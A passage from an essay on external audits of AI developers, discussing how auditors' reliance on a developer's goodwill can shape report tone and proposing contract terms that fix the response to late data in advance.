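Concern for the relationship can also affect how auditors write their reports. OpenAI commented on the published report's emphasis and tone as well as its accuracy, and the investigators made some changes in response. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell how differently they would have written the report if they had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. Auditors would face less of this pressure if the contract fixed the response to a late record in advance. Every report involving a late record would then include a note giving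 the due and arrival dates, so publishing the note would not look hostile.

In a voluntary audit, the contract could make an extension and a factual note the automatic response to late data, and reserve harsher remedies for concealment. An honest developer would risk little by accepting those terms, since an innocent delay would lead only to some lost time and perhaps a sentence in the report. A developer that meant to hide bad results would risk more and might refuse the audit. Its refusal would leave the public with less information about its models, but would also prevent it from getting an auditor's endorsement by hiding its worst runs.
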